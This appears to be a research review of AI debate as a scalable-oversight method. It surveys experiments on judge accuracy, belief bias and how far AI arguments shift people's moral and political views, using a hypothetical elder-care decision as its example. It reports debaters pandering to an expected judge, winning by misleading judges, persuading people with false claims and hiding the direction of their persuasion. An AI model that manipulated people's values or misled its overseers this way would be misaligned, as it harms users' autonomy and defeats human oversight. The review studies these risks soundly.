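With an answer key, researchers can give one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, compare debate with other ways of advising a judge, and notice when a debater wins by misleading the judge. Without a key, opposite verdicts would look equally successful. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked for claims that reliable sources could settle and whose false versions sounded plausible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming problems and logic puzzles, where correctness is easiest to measure. These choices are sensible,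 but they limit what the accuracy figures show. A score of 80 per cent would show that debate can often lead judges to the correct answer when there is one. Debate could affect judges quite differently when their answer depends on how they weigh one good against another.

### Hidden passages and visible answers

The best-known early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long passages that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. The consultant's answer was correct half the time. Human judges were right in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as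 debaters. People who judged these debates answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had only the question and the possible answers.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker language models and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Part of the earlier gain probably came from debaters finding the right lines in the passage for the judge.

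The daughter's factual questions are like questions about the hidden passage, since a debater can look up the answers, such as which local providers offer help at night. Her open questions have no equivalent source except perhaps her own preferences, which the debaters know no better than she does.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate without hidden information. A model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and a developer could use that label as a reward in training. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Adding the critic improved the labels for three of the five debater-judge pairs and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judge's rate of wrongly approving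 solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the study acknowledges, but both conditions are plausible. They are also hard to apply to an open question. A critic can object to a program by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. If a critic objects that the daughter undervalues her father's independence, the daughter has nothing comparable to work through. A researcher also could not show that the critic was better than the daughter at telling good tradeoffs from bad ones, because that would require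 an answer key.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people come to a debate with views of their own. Belief bias is people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems believable. Confirmation bias is their broader tendency to favour information that supports what they already think.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The answer key came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles. Both groups started with a little over 60 per cent of their answers correct. Then either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated over three rounds, one arguing for "true" and the other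 for "false" and both citing sources, or a single copy acted as consultant.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both became about seven points more accurate after debate. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, largely because consultancy made them less accurate. When they started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 39.5 per cent of their final answers were right. Sceptics were about five points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

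Some of debate's overall advantage may come from the choice of judges. After the consultancy sessions, the researchers picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people might have gained more from any kind of advice, and they had already practised the task. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

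The prior beliefs in this experiment were about facts, so a judge who held on to a false one was mistaken. Two people could agree on every factual claim about masks and vaccines and still disagree about whether a city should have closed its schools. The experiment gives no reason to expect debate to resolve that disagreement.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who already know the AI system's answer. They gave 192 participants four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its answer was right on three of the four questions. Everyone discussed the questions with the model, but half first read arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

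Participants who had read both arguments ended at 73 per cent accuracy, and the others at 69 per cent. The improvement did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group beat the 75 per cent that they could have scored by always accepting the model's answer. But participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate when it was wrong. This last result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. In a second study, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were false.

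Resisting the model therefore helped on some questions and hurt on others, and Recchia and colleagues could use the answer key to add up the effects. Nobody knows how often an AI system is right about the daughter's open questions, such as the value of a front door. If a debate made her less willing to follow the system's recommendation, a researcher could measure the change but could not tell whether it was an improvement or a loss.

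### People and models as judges of scientific claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that no supersonic passenger aircraft ever flew. Someone who believes this will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States treated such aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim.

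Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to be significant. The gain from debate is encouraging, but random guessing would score 50 per cent, so part of the gain could have come from judges abandoning a mistaken first opinion and guessing. Groups that voted after reading the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the question after the debate gave no additional benefit.

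The researchers also tried language models as judges, with mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |

These models knew most of the answers before they read any arguments, so they had less to learn than the people did. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. A model told to believe something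 may simply be following the instruction, so these figures are only a rough guide to belief bias. Even so, developers who plan to let a model decide most debates, as Irving and colleagues propose, can't assume that debate will help models as it helped people.

Without the answer key, Claude Sonnet 4's behavior would have looked the same in both conditions, because its confidence in its initial view rose each time after it was given both sides. A person with settled values might reasonably become more confident too, if the debate reminded her why she held them.

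### Moral dilemmas and contested questions

The experiment closest to the daughter's open questions is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2025). It tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another is whether to attend a concert if it means letting a brother go home from hospital alone.

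The questions had no answer key to show which debater was lying, so the researchers used the debaters' own views. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions five times each and took each model's most common answer as its view. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded every one that any of the four models answered inconsistently. If a model later argued for the opposite side, they counted it as arguing against its beliefs.

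This left 145 questions and made it more credible to say that the debaters had beliefs, though Carro and colleagues still describe their way of measuring beliefs as relatively weak. It also removed the questions most like the daughter's, where the answer depends on the wording. Some of the remaining questions involve very little conflict, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications or a judge should take a bribe. The results therefore apply mainly to moral questions on which the debaters had firm views.

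### Choosing the side that suits the judge

Before each sequential debate, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend and described the judge it would have to convince. They wrote each description, or persona, to clash with the model's own view. A model that put duty ahead of retribution, for example, faced a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that suited the persona, but much less often when the prompt did not describe the judge.

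The prompt gave the models the goal of persuading, so switching was a reasonable way to follow it. Debate training would reward the same behaviour. A debater who learns that the daughter is anxious could pander to her by arguing for safety, without making any false claim.

The effect could be worse under the original rules of debate, which let both debaters give the same answer. If both expected the daughter to favour the facility, both might propose it, and she would hear no argument for home. The experiment prevented this by automatically assigning the second debater the opposite side.

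Debaters adapted their choice of side to the judge they expected. The experiment did not test whether pandering works, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never played the persona that the debaters had read about and was instructed to be analytical and objective.

### Arguing for one's own view

Each pair of models debated every question, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the simultaneous format, neither debater saw the other's statement until the round was over, and each model argued both sides. The strongest debater, o3, won more than 70 per cent of the time. All four models did better when they defended the view they held before the debate.

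Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own views on the questions, which they did not measure, could explain the result just as well. They grouped the questions by the moral norm the models favoured, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise, which suggests the four debaters mostly agreed with one another. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with them too, a debater arguing for its own view was also arguing for the judge's, and would have won more often without arguing any better.

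A further result makes this explanation more likely. Another model, GPT-5, rated pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on a question, one for its own view and one against. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments. The side with the better-rated arguments tended to lose, which is consistent with belief bias in the judge. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-5 read individual arguments while the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read whole debates.

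Speaking order also mattered. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's statement before replying and also spoke last. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won significantly more in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of speaking last from that of having an extra chance to reply.

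### A judge who keeps giving the same verdict

Despite these influences, the judge usually chose the same side of a question when it judged further debates about it. Average agreement was 85.9 per cent in sequential debates, 84.5 per cent in simultaneous ones and 77.7 per cent in consultancy. The researchers varied the debaters and the sides they took between repeats.

These percentages are the share of verdicts that went to whichever side won more often, so they cannot fall below 50 per cent, and even a judge who tossed a coin would usually score higher than that. With 12 verdicts per question in the sequential debates, 24 in the simultaneous debates and 8 in consultancy, coin tosses would average about 61, 58 and 64 per cent respectively. The judge was much more consistent than a coin, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests. Consultancy had the lowest agreement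 even though chance alone would have given it the highest.

One encouraging explanation is that the judge is hard to manipulate, and reaches the same verdict from the reasons on each side whichever model is arguing. A less encouraging one is that the judge's prior beliefs determined the verdict and the arguments barely mattered. Carro and colleagues think prior beliefs played a substantial role. Easy questions are a third possible explanation, since nearly any judge would refuse to endorse a bribe, however well a debater argued for it.

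The arguments had some effect on the verdicts. If the judge had always picked the same side of each question, o3 could not have won more than half of its debates, because it argued both sides equally often. The advantage of speaking second also shows that the judge's prior view was not the only influence. Perhaps the arguments and the speaking order mattered mainly on questions where the judge had no firm opinion, but the overall averages are not enough to confirm this.

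Researchers could separate the explanations by changing what the judge hears. Suppose the judge favours home in nine out of ten debates about the father. The debaters now add that his doctor expects him to be unable to stand by spring, and that nobody can be with him at night. A judge who weighs reasons should lean more towards the facility, while one who relies on a prior would keep choosing home. In another version, the debaters change only the wording, so that "his own front door" becomes "an unsupervised house". This should have little effect on a judge who is hard to manipulate. Stability would be reassuring if the judge's verdicts shifted with the new facts but not much with the new wording.

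It also matters whose prior determines the outcome. If the daughter is the judge and her existing values settle every debate, debate has added little, but the decision is still hers, which it would not be if Claude 3.5 Haiku decided in her place.

### Questions on which people disagree

Carro and colleagues made the judge pick one of two sides, but Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) allowed a tie in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected questions on which people are likely to disagree, covering moral dilemmas, cultural norms, personal tastes, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. The questions include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70 per cent of respondents agreed.

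The experiment used five language models in three set-ups. In the first, a model answered a question directly and could say that the matter was debatable. In the second, a model judged between an argument for each side and could declare a tie. In the third, two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the judge could also declare a tie.

The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but much less often as judges. On matters of taste, the share of neutral verdicts after a debate was 22 to 58 percentage points lower than the share of neutral direct answers, depending on the model. The drop was usually larger when the judge saw one argument per side and no debate, so debate itself was probably not the main cause. One of the exceptions was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which gave more neutral verdicts after debates about ambiguous sentences than when it answered directly.

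How often a debate ended in a tie depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues paired each model as judge with each model as debater. Whichever model was debating, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65 per cent. The experiment on moral questions used Claude 3.5 Haiku as its only judge, so these results fit the suspicion that the judge's own dispositions produced much of the stability in that experiment.

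Ties are an imperfect measure of whether a judge recognises that a question is open. Some judges declared a tie because both arguments were well written. A judge can also be wrong to stay neutral, since people may disagree about a question that has a correct answer. The researchers note that a developer may want a model to take a stand where people or legal systems disagree.

They also compared the judges' verdicts with the spread of human answers, where they had it, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups give each answer in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ more. In the tests without a debate, judges that gave more consistent verdicts matched people's answers less well. The measure could reveal a model that always favours safety when half the population would favour independence. It would be less useful for one undecided daughter, because a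 hundred people can split evenly even when each of them is certain.

### Measures that do not need an answer key

Researchers can still learn a good deal about a debate whose verdict they cannot mark as right or wrong. Several of the measures that they could use have appeared in these experiments, and each has a blind spot:

| Measure | What the researcher does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
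| Stability under reordering | Presents the same statements in a different order | The judge may have ignored all of them |
| Stability under swapped sides | Has the same debaters exchange positions and argue again | The judge may have favoured one position from the start |
| Change from the prior view | Asks some judges for their view before the debate | A change may come from learning or from manipulation |
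| Response to a relevant fact | Adds a fact that ought to affect the choice | Somebody has to decide which facts ought to matter |
| Later endorsement | Asks the judge weeks afterwards whether she still agrees | She may be defending a choice that she has already made |

Reordering the statements is simple when the debaters speak simultaneously, because neither statement in a round answers the other. In a sequential debate, the second statement would make no sense if it came first, so researchers have to rerun the debate with the other debater opening. The same model can judge both versions without remembering the earlier one, whereas a test on people requires two groups of judges.

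Having debaters swap sides shows how much a verdict depends on who argued for it. Suppose Alice and Bob debate 100 questions about care, then exchange positions and debate them again. The same plan wins both times on 80 questions, so the debaters' skill probably did not decide those. Alice wins both times on the other 20, so her skill may well have decided them. A developer could reasonably insist that the same debater win both times on only a few questions before trusting debate with the father's case. But that number would also be low if the judge ignored both debaters, so it is only useful alongside a test of whether relevant facts change the verdict.

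Later endorsement is closest to what the daughter cares about, because she will have to live with the decision, but it is also the hardest to measure. The experiments with human judges recorded their final answers during the session, and a model judge doesn't experience the results of its decision. People can also grow attached to a choice because they made it, so a high rate of later endorsement would prove little on its own.

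A comparison between groups would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign similar judges to hear either the case for home or the case for the facility first. A month later, before anyone knew how the father was doing, they would give every judge the same written summary of both cases and ask whether she still accepted her verdict. Suppose the speaking order had led most of one group to choose home and most of the other to choose the facility. If nearly everyone in both groups still approved of their verdicts, that approval would be weak evidence for either plan. If many of those who chose the facility now wished they had chosen home, and few of the others had changed their minds, the researchers would have some evidence that the order had misled the judges who chose the facility.

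## How far AI arguments move people's moral judgements

A debater facing an undecided judge can find out what she values and argue from that, or try to change her values. Debate training rewards both equally, because the reward depends only on the verdict. This matters more if AI systems can easily shift people's values, which several research teams measured in studies published in 2026.

### Moving people in opposite directions

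Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never deliberately sacrificing a bystander, and the other from consequences, favouring whatever produced the most well-being overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

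In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has the best overall result, so judging by consequences favours it and judging by rules rejects it. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little, and both outlooks reject it. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives one score for consequences and one for rules. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where the outlooks agree and four of the ten where they conflict scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for consequences. Her score for rules is 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, an estimate of how often she rejects harm when consequences do not decide her answer.

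After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, which scored 0.98 higher on consequences. If the scores follow bell curves, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about three times in four. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are substantial, but the final test reused the dilemmas people had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers without adopting a new outlook.

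In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a control group who met no chatbot, and found similar immediate shifts. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimate that the rule-based chatbot lowered agreement with ten of the policies by strengthening people's attachment to rules. The other chatbot had no such effect. These estimates are less secure than the main result because the researchers randomised which chatbot people met, but not the moral scores through which the effect supposedly passed.

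Other experiments challenged a judgement that people had already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults about two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley: pulling a switch to send it towards one person, and pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Each participant then read aloud an argument against their own answer, which GPT-4o had generated in advance. About 32 per cent changed their answer on the switch and 37 per cent on the footbridge.

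| Dilemma | Younger adults who changed sides | Older adults who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in these reversals fell just short of statistical significance. People who had found a dilemma difficult changed sides more often, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. The daughter finds her decision difficult too, so she may be more persuadable than the average participant. But the experiment had no control group that judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so some of the reversals might have happened anyway. The researchers also asked for the second judgement immediately and did not check later whether people kept to it.

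In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested five-minute conversations on 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated the immorality of acts, such as promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 to 9. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, with 47 people still taking part, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7.

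The abstract reports effect sizes between 0.74 and 1.58 straight after the conversations and says the effect grew over the two weeks. Those figures do not fit the paper's own significance tests. Values of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 would fit, which suggests that the paper gives the standard deviation of the changes in place of the effect size. The growth over the two weeks was not statistically significant.

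Pushing every rating towards the middle also makes the effect of discussion harder to isolate, because extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this with scenarios that people rated twice but did not discuss. Those ratings did not shift during the session, so discussion seems to have caused the immediate change in the others. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed scenarios fell too, so the same drift could explain part of the lasting change.

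### Reasons and sheer volume

An AI system's moral verdict seems to influence people more when it comes with reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 165 people answered 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered without outside influence. Others answered on a video call after four people secretly working for the researchers had all given the same answer. The rest first heard recorded verdicts presented as an AI system's, and for one group the recordings also gave a sentence or two of justification. The paper reports that the AI verdicts with reasons moved people about as much as the human majority did. Verdicts without reasons moved them much less, by 0.8 standard deviations.

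People also wrote their answers down privately. In the human-majority group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard the AI system's reasons. People in the first group were often going along with the others only in public. Still, the result deserves little weight until somebody repeats it, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the scripted answers favoured rules or consequences. It also counts closeness to the uninfluenced group's answers as conformity, although the scripted answers were supposed to oppose that group's answers.

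Much stronger evidence about what persuades people comes from politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems included recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI systems moved people about 13 points further, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, about 8, and ordinary members of the public about 5. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system.

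The AI systems' advantage came largely from the volume of text they produced. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

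A policy proposal involves both facts and values, so the 13 points could reflect changed beliefs about what a policy would do as well as changed views about what matters. The moral dilemmas isolate values better because they stipulate the facts, but those experiments used older models. It is therefore uncertain how far the best current systems can shift someone's values alone.

### How long the changes last

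In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals. Among these people, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The moral experiments followed people for two weeks at most, so their effects may fade similarly.

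An effect that fades can still do lasting damage if someone acts on it. Suppose a debate leads the daughter to favour the care facility, the executor accepts a place the next morning, and the family sells the house. If her view drifts back over the following months, she will no longer agree with the decision but will be unable to undo it. If a decision can wait, the executor could ask her again after a few weeks before doing anything irreversible.

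### People who ask for a moral verdict

Outside the laboratory, people often ask AI systems to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who handed over moral judgements in a way that could let Claude's values override their own. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. In one group of such conversations, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude gave confident verdicts, which the users seldom questioned.

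These figures measure opportunities for influence. Sharma and colleagues detected no user whose value judgements had actually become distorted, but they warn that it may still have happened. Their method relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and a person may not notice such a change for years, if at all.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those that put people's beliefs, values or actions at moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. If developers train a model of the judge on people's immediate reactions, debaters trained to score well with that model might learn to do the daughter's moral thinking for her, because users seem to like that.

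### Whether an opponent cancels the effect

None of these experiments had a second persuader argue the other side. Rahman and colleagues had people judge debates about facts, and Carro and colleagues had a language model judge moral debates. Neither study shows how far two opposing AI systems would move a person's values.

The opponent would arguably cancel the effect. If the daughter's initial lean towards home is *x* on some scale, and Alice pushes her *a* points towards home while Bob pushes her *b* points towards the facility, she ends at *x* + *a* − *b*. When the pushes are equal, the verdict depends only on *x*. Real persuasion may not be additive, but the rules of debate help keep the pushes equal. Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model with the same word limit, so neither can gain an advantage by writing more. Bob can also expose a false claim that the daughter would have missed,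 and under the rules proposed by Irving and colleagues, a single exposed falsehood can lose Alice the debate.

Bob and Alice may still differ in how far they move people's judgements. The table uses figures from the political experiments, giving Bob the 13 points for an AI system at full speed and Alice the 8 points for a champion debater.

| Daughter's initial lean | Alice's push towards home | Bob's push towards the facility | Where she ends |
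|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points towards home | 13 | 13 | 20 points towards home |
| 20 points towards home | 8 | 13 | 15 points towards home |
| 2 points towards home | 8 | 13 | 3 points towards the facility |
| No lean | 8 | 13 | 5 points towards the facility |

Only a clear preference withstands the mismatch, so an opponent protects the daughter least on open questions, where she most needs protection.

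Equally skilled debaters may not influence a judge equally, because one side's case may be easier to make vivid. Bob, arguing for the facility, can describe to the daughter her father lying on the kitchen floor all night with a broken hip, while Alice has to describe the slow loss of small freedoms, such as deciding when to have breakfast. Having them switch sides would not help, since whoever argued for the facility would still have the more vivid example. Tests on model judges might also miss the problem. Hwang and colleagues found that vivid language changed few of their models' decisions, but it might have more effect on a frightened daughter.

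A debater also has no reason to object to a kind of appeal that helps both sides. Alice might tell the daughter that she will never forgive herself for taking her father out of his home, while Bob tells her that she will never forgive herself if her father stays and falls. Neither will suggest that she set her guilt aside, because both are relying on it. Even if the two appeals cancel out exactly, the daughter may stop asking what would be best for her father and start asking which outcome would make her feel less guilty.

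### Could the debater have won the other side?

Asking whether the same debater could have won arguing for the opposite answer helps to separate the daughter's preferences from the debater's influence. If it could have, her verdict mostly reflects which side it argued.

Suppose that half of all people in the daughter's position prefer home and half prefer the facility, and that Alice argues for home to 100 people from each group. She persuades 95 of those who prefer home and 85 of those who prefer the facility. Only 95 of the 180 verdicts for home, or 53 per cent, then match the person's preference. An executor learns almost nothing from such a verdict, since a guess would be right half the time. If Alice had persuaded only 15 of those who prefer the facility, 95 of the 110 verdicts for home, or 86 per cent, would match. If the daughter has no preference yet, her verdict cannot match one.

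To run this test, researchers would have to push comparable people towards opposite answers. Only one of the experiments comes close:

| Experiment | Direction in which the persuader pushed |
|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Towards rules or consequences, chosen at random |
| Teng and colleagues | Down from high ratings and up from low ones |
| Tamura and colleagues | Against each person's first answer |
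| Venerina and colleagues | Towards the same scripted answers for everyone |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | In favour of each policy proposal |

In the experiment with random outlooks, the gaps between the groups imply that the choice of chatbot accounted for a little under a fifth of the variation in people's scores straight after the conversations. The rest came from chance and from differences between the people, so a verdict from these participants would still have depended a good deal on who they were. The chatbot's influence was large for one session, but far from the extreme case in which Alice persuades nearly everyone.

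A debater who can win either side of a tradeoff has not necessarily done anything wrong. Both wins may rest on good reasons, whereas one of two opposing wins on a factual question must be a mistake. Alice might argue for home by pointing out that the father's friends visit him because they live on his street, or for the facility by pointing out that he would no longer eat every meal alone. The daughter may have overlooked either point, and either could be a good reason to change her mind. The executor still could not treat her verdict as a preference she had held all along, but the daughter would have learnt something about her father's life.

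People often change their moral views for good reasons, so measuring only how far their views move does not show whether they learned something or were manipulated. To lower a rating, the chatbot in the Hong Kong conversations was instructed to raise considerations such as the pressure a wrongdoer was under and whether the harm could be undone. These are relevant, and someone who had not thought of them may have ended with a better-founded judgement. But if that person's first rating had been below 5, the chatbot would have stressed the victims and the lasting harm instead, and it was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

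## Pointing out inconsistencies in someone's values

A debater could try to change the daughter's mind without appealing to guilt or fear, just by pointing out conflicts among commitments she already has. Debate relies on this kind of consistency check. The hope in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is that a strong judge will test whether arguments are consistent with themselves and with facts the judge can check, and that honest arguments will seem more consistent than misleading ones.

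In a factual debate, a contradiction exposes an error. If Bob says that a local agency sends carers at night, and later says that nobody in the area works after eight, at least one of his statements is false, and the daughter can hold that against him. But if her own values contradict each other, no debater has made a mistake, and there may be no fact that shows her which one to give up.

### Three commitments that cannot all stand

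Suppose the daughter accepts all of these statements:

1. Her father's informed wish decides where he lives.
2. He must not live with a serious risk that the family could avoid.
3. His informed wish is to stay at home, where he would face a serious risk that the family could avoid.

Let W be "his informed wish is to live at home", R be "home carries a serious, avoidable risk" and H be "he should live at home". The rule about his wish then implies W → H, the rule about risk implies R → not H, and the last statement is W and R. Any two of the three can be true together, but all three cannot. She therefore has to give up at least one of them, though logic alone doesn't determine which.

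| What she gives up | What she believes instead | Where he lives |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about his wish | His wish matters a great deal, but cannot justify a serious, avoidable risk | The facility |
| The rule about risk | He may run a serious risk if he understands and accepts it | Home |
| The claim that he would choose home | Once informed, he would choose the facility | The facility |
| The claim that home carries a serious, avoidable risk | The risk is small, or the facility would be no safer | Home |

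The last two rows are ways of correcting the third statement, and debaters can usefully argue about them. Perhaps her father has never visited the facility and would like it, or perhaps rails and better lighting would prevent most of the falls. Somebody can check by asking him or having the house inspected. Deciding what counts as "serious" still requires judgement, but evidence could settle much of the dispute.

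If the third statement stands, the daughter has to give up one of the rules. Alice, arguing for home, reminds her that she let her father decide whether to have a heart operation that was more dangerous than a year of falls. Alice concludes that she should give up the rule about risk. Bob reminds her that she took away her father's car keys against his wishes, and concludes that she should give up the rule about his wish. Both memories are accurate, and both debaters point out the same contradiction, but they use it to support opposite plans.

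The daughter could also weaken a rule without abandoning it. She might let her father's wish decide unless his yearly chance of a serious injury exceeds some limit. If that chance is 10 per cent at home, he moves to the facility under a limit of 5 per cent and stays at home under a limit of 20 per cent. Both limits are consistent, so a debater who persuades her to accept one for the sake of consistency has also chosen where her father lives.

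### Consistency reasoning

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar view this kind of argument more favourably. In what they call consistency reasoning, a person notices that she has responded differently to two cases that seem alike in every morally relevant respect. If she can't find a relevant difference, she revises the response that seems harder to defend.

One example comes from Norway under Nazi occupation. A family sheltered Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter who had collapsed at their door. The mother wanted to give him up, because the Nazis would kill the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position, and she changed her mind. Peter Singer argues similarly that someone who would ruin a suit to save a child from drowning in a pond should also pay to save a starving child far away.

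Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, suggest that consistency reasoning has helped to improve societies. For example, many people learnt that a friend or relative they admired was gay, saw nothing wrong with that person, and concluded that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. They also describe an experiment in which people who strongly agreed that one should do whatever saves the most lives became less confident in that principle after reading about killing one patient so that his organs could save five others.

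An analogy could help the daughter in the same way. Suppose a friend mentions the daughter's aunt, who is as old as her father, falls as often and lives alone in a house with steep stairs. The daughter has never thought that her aunt must move. She may realise that her rule about risk expressed her fear of losing her father rather than a general principle. She would then understand her values better, though she would still have to decide how much that fear should count.

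It is uncertain whether consistency reasoning has caused much moral progress. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) finds that Campbell and Kumar cite only three papers to show that it changes people's moral opinions, all on order effects in trolley dilemmas. In one, reading first about killing one person by direct contact to save five shifted people's judgments of a less direct killing by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Campbell and Kumar infer that readers saw no relevant difference between the cases and made their answers consistent. But the shift has other possible explanations, and it is small compared with coming to believe that slavery is wrong. Even if Campbell and Kumar are right, these readers' verdicts depended partly on which case they read first.

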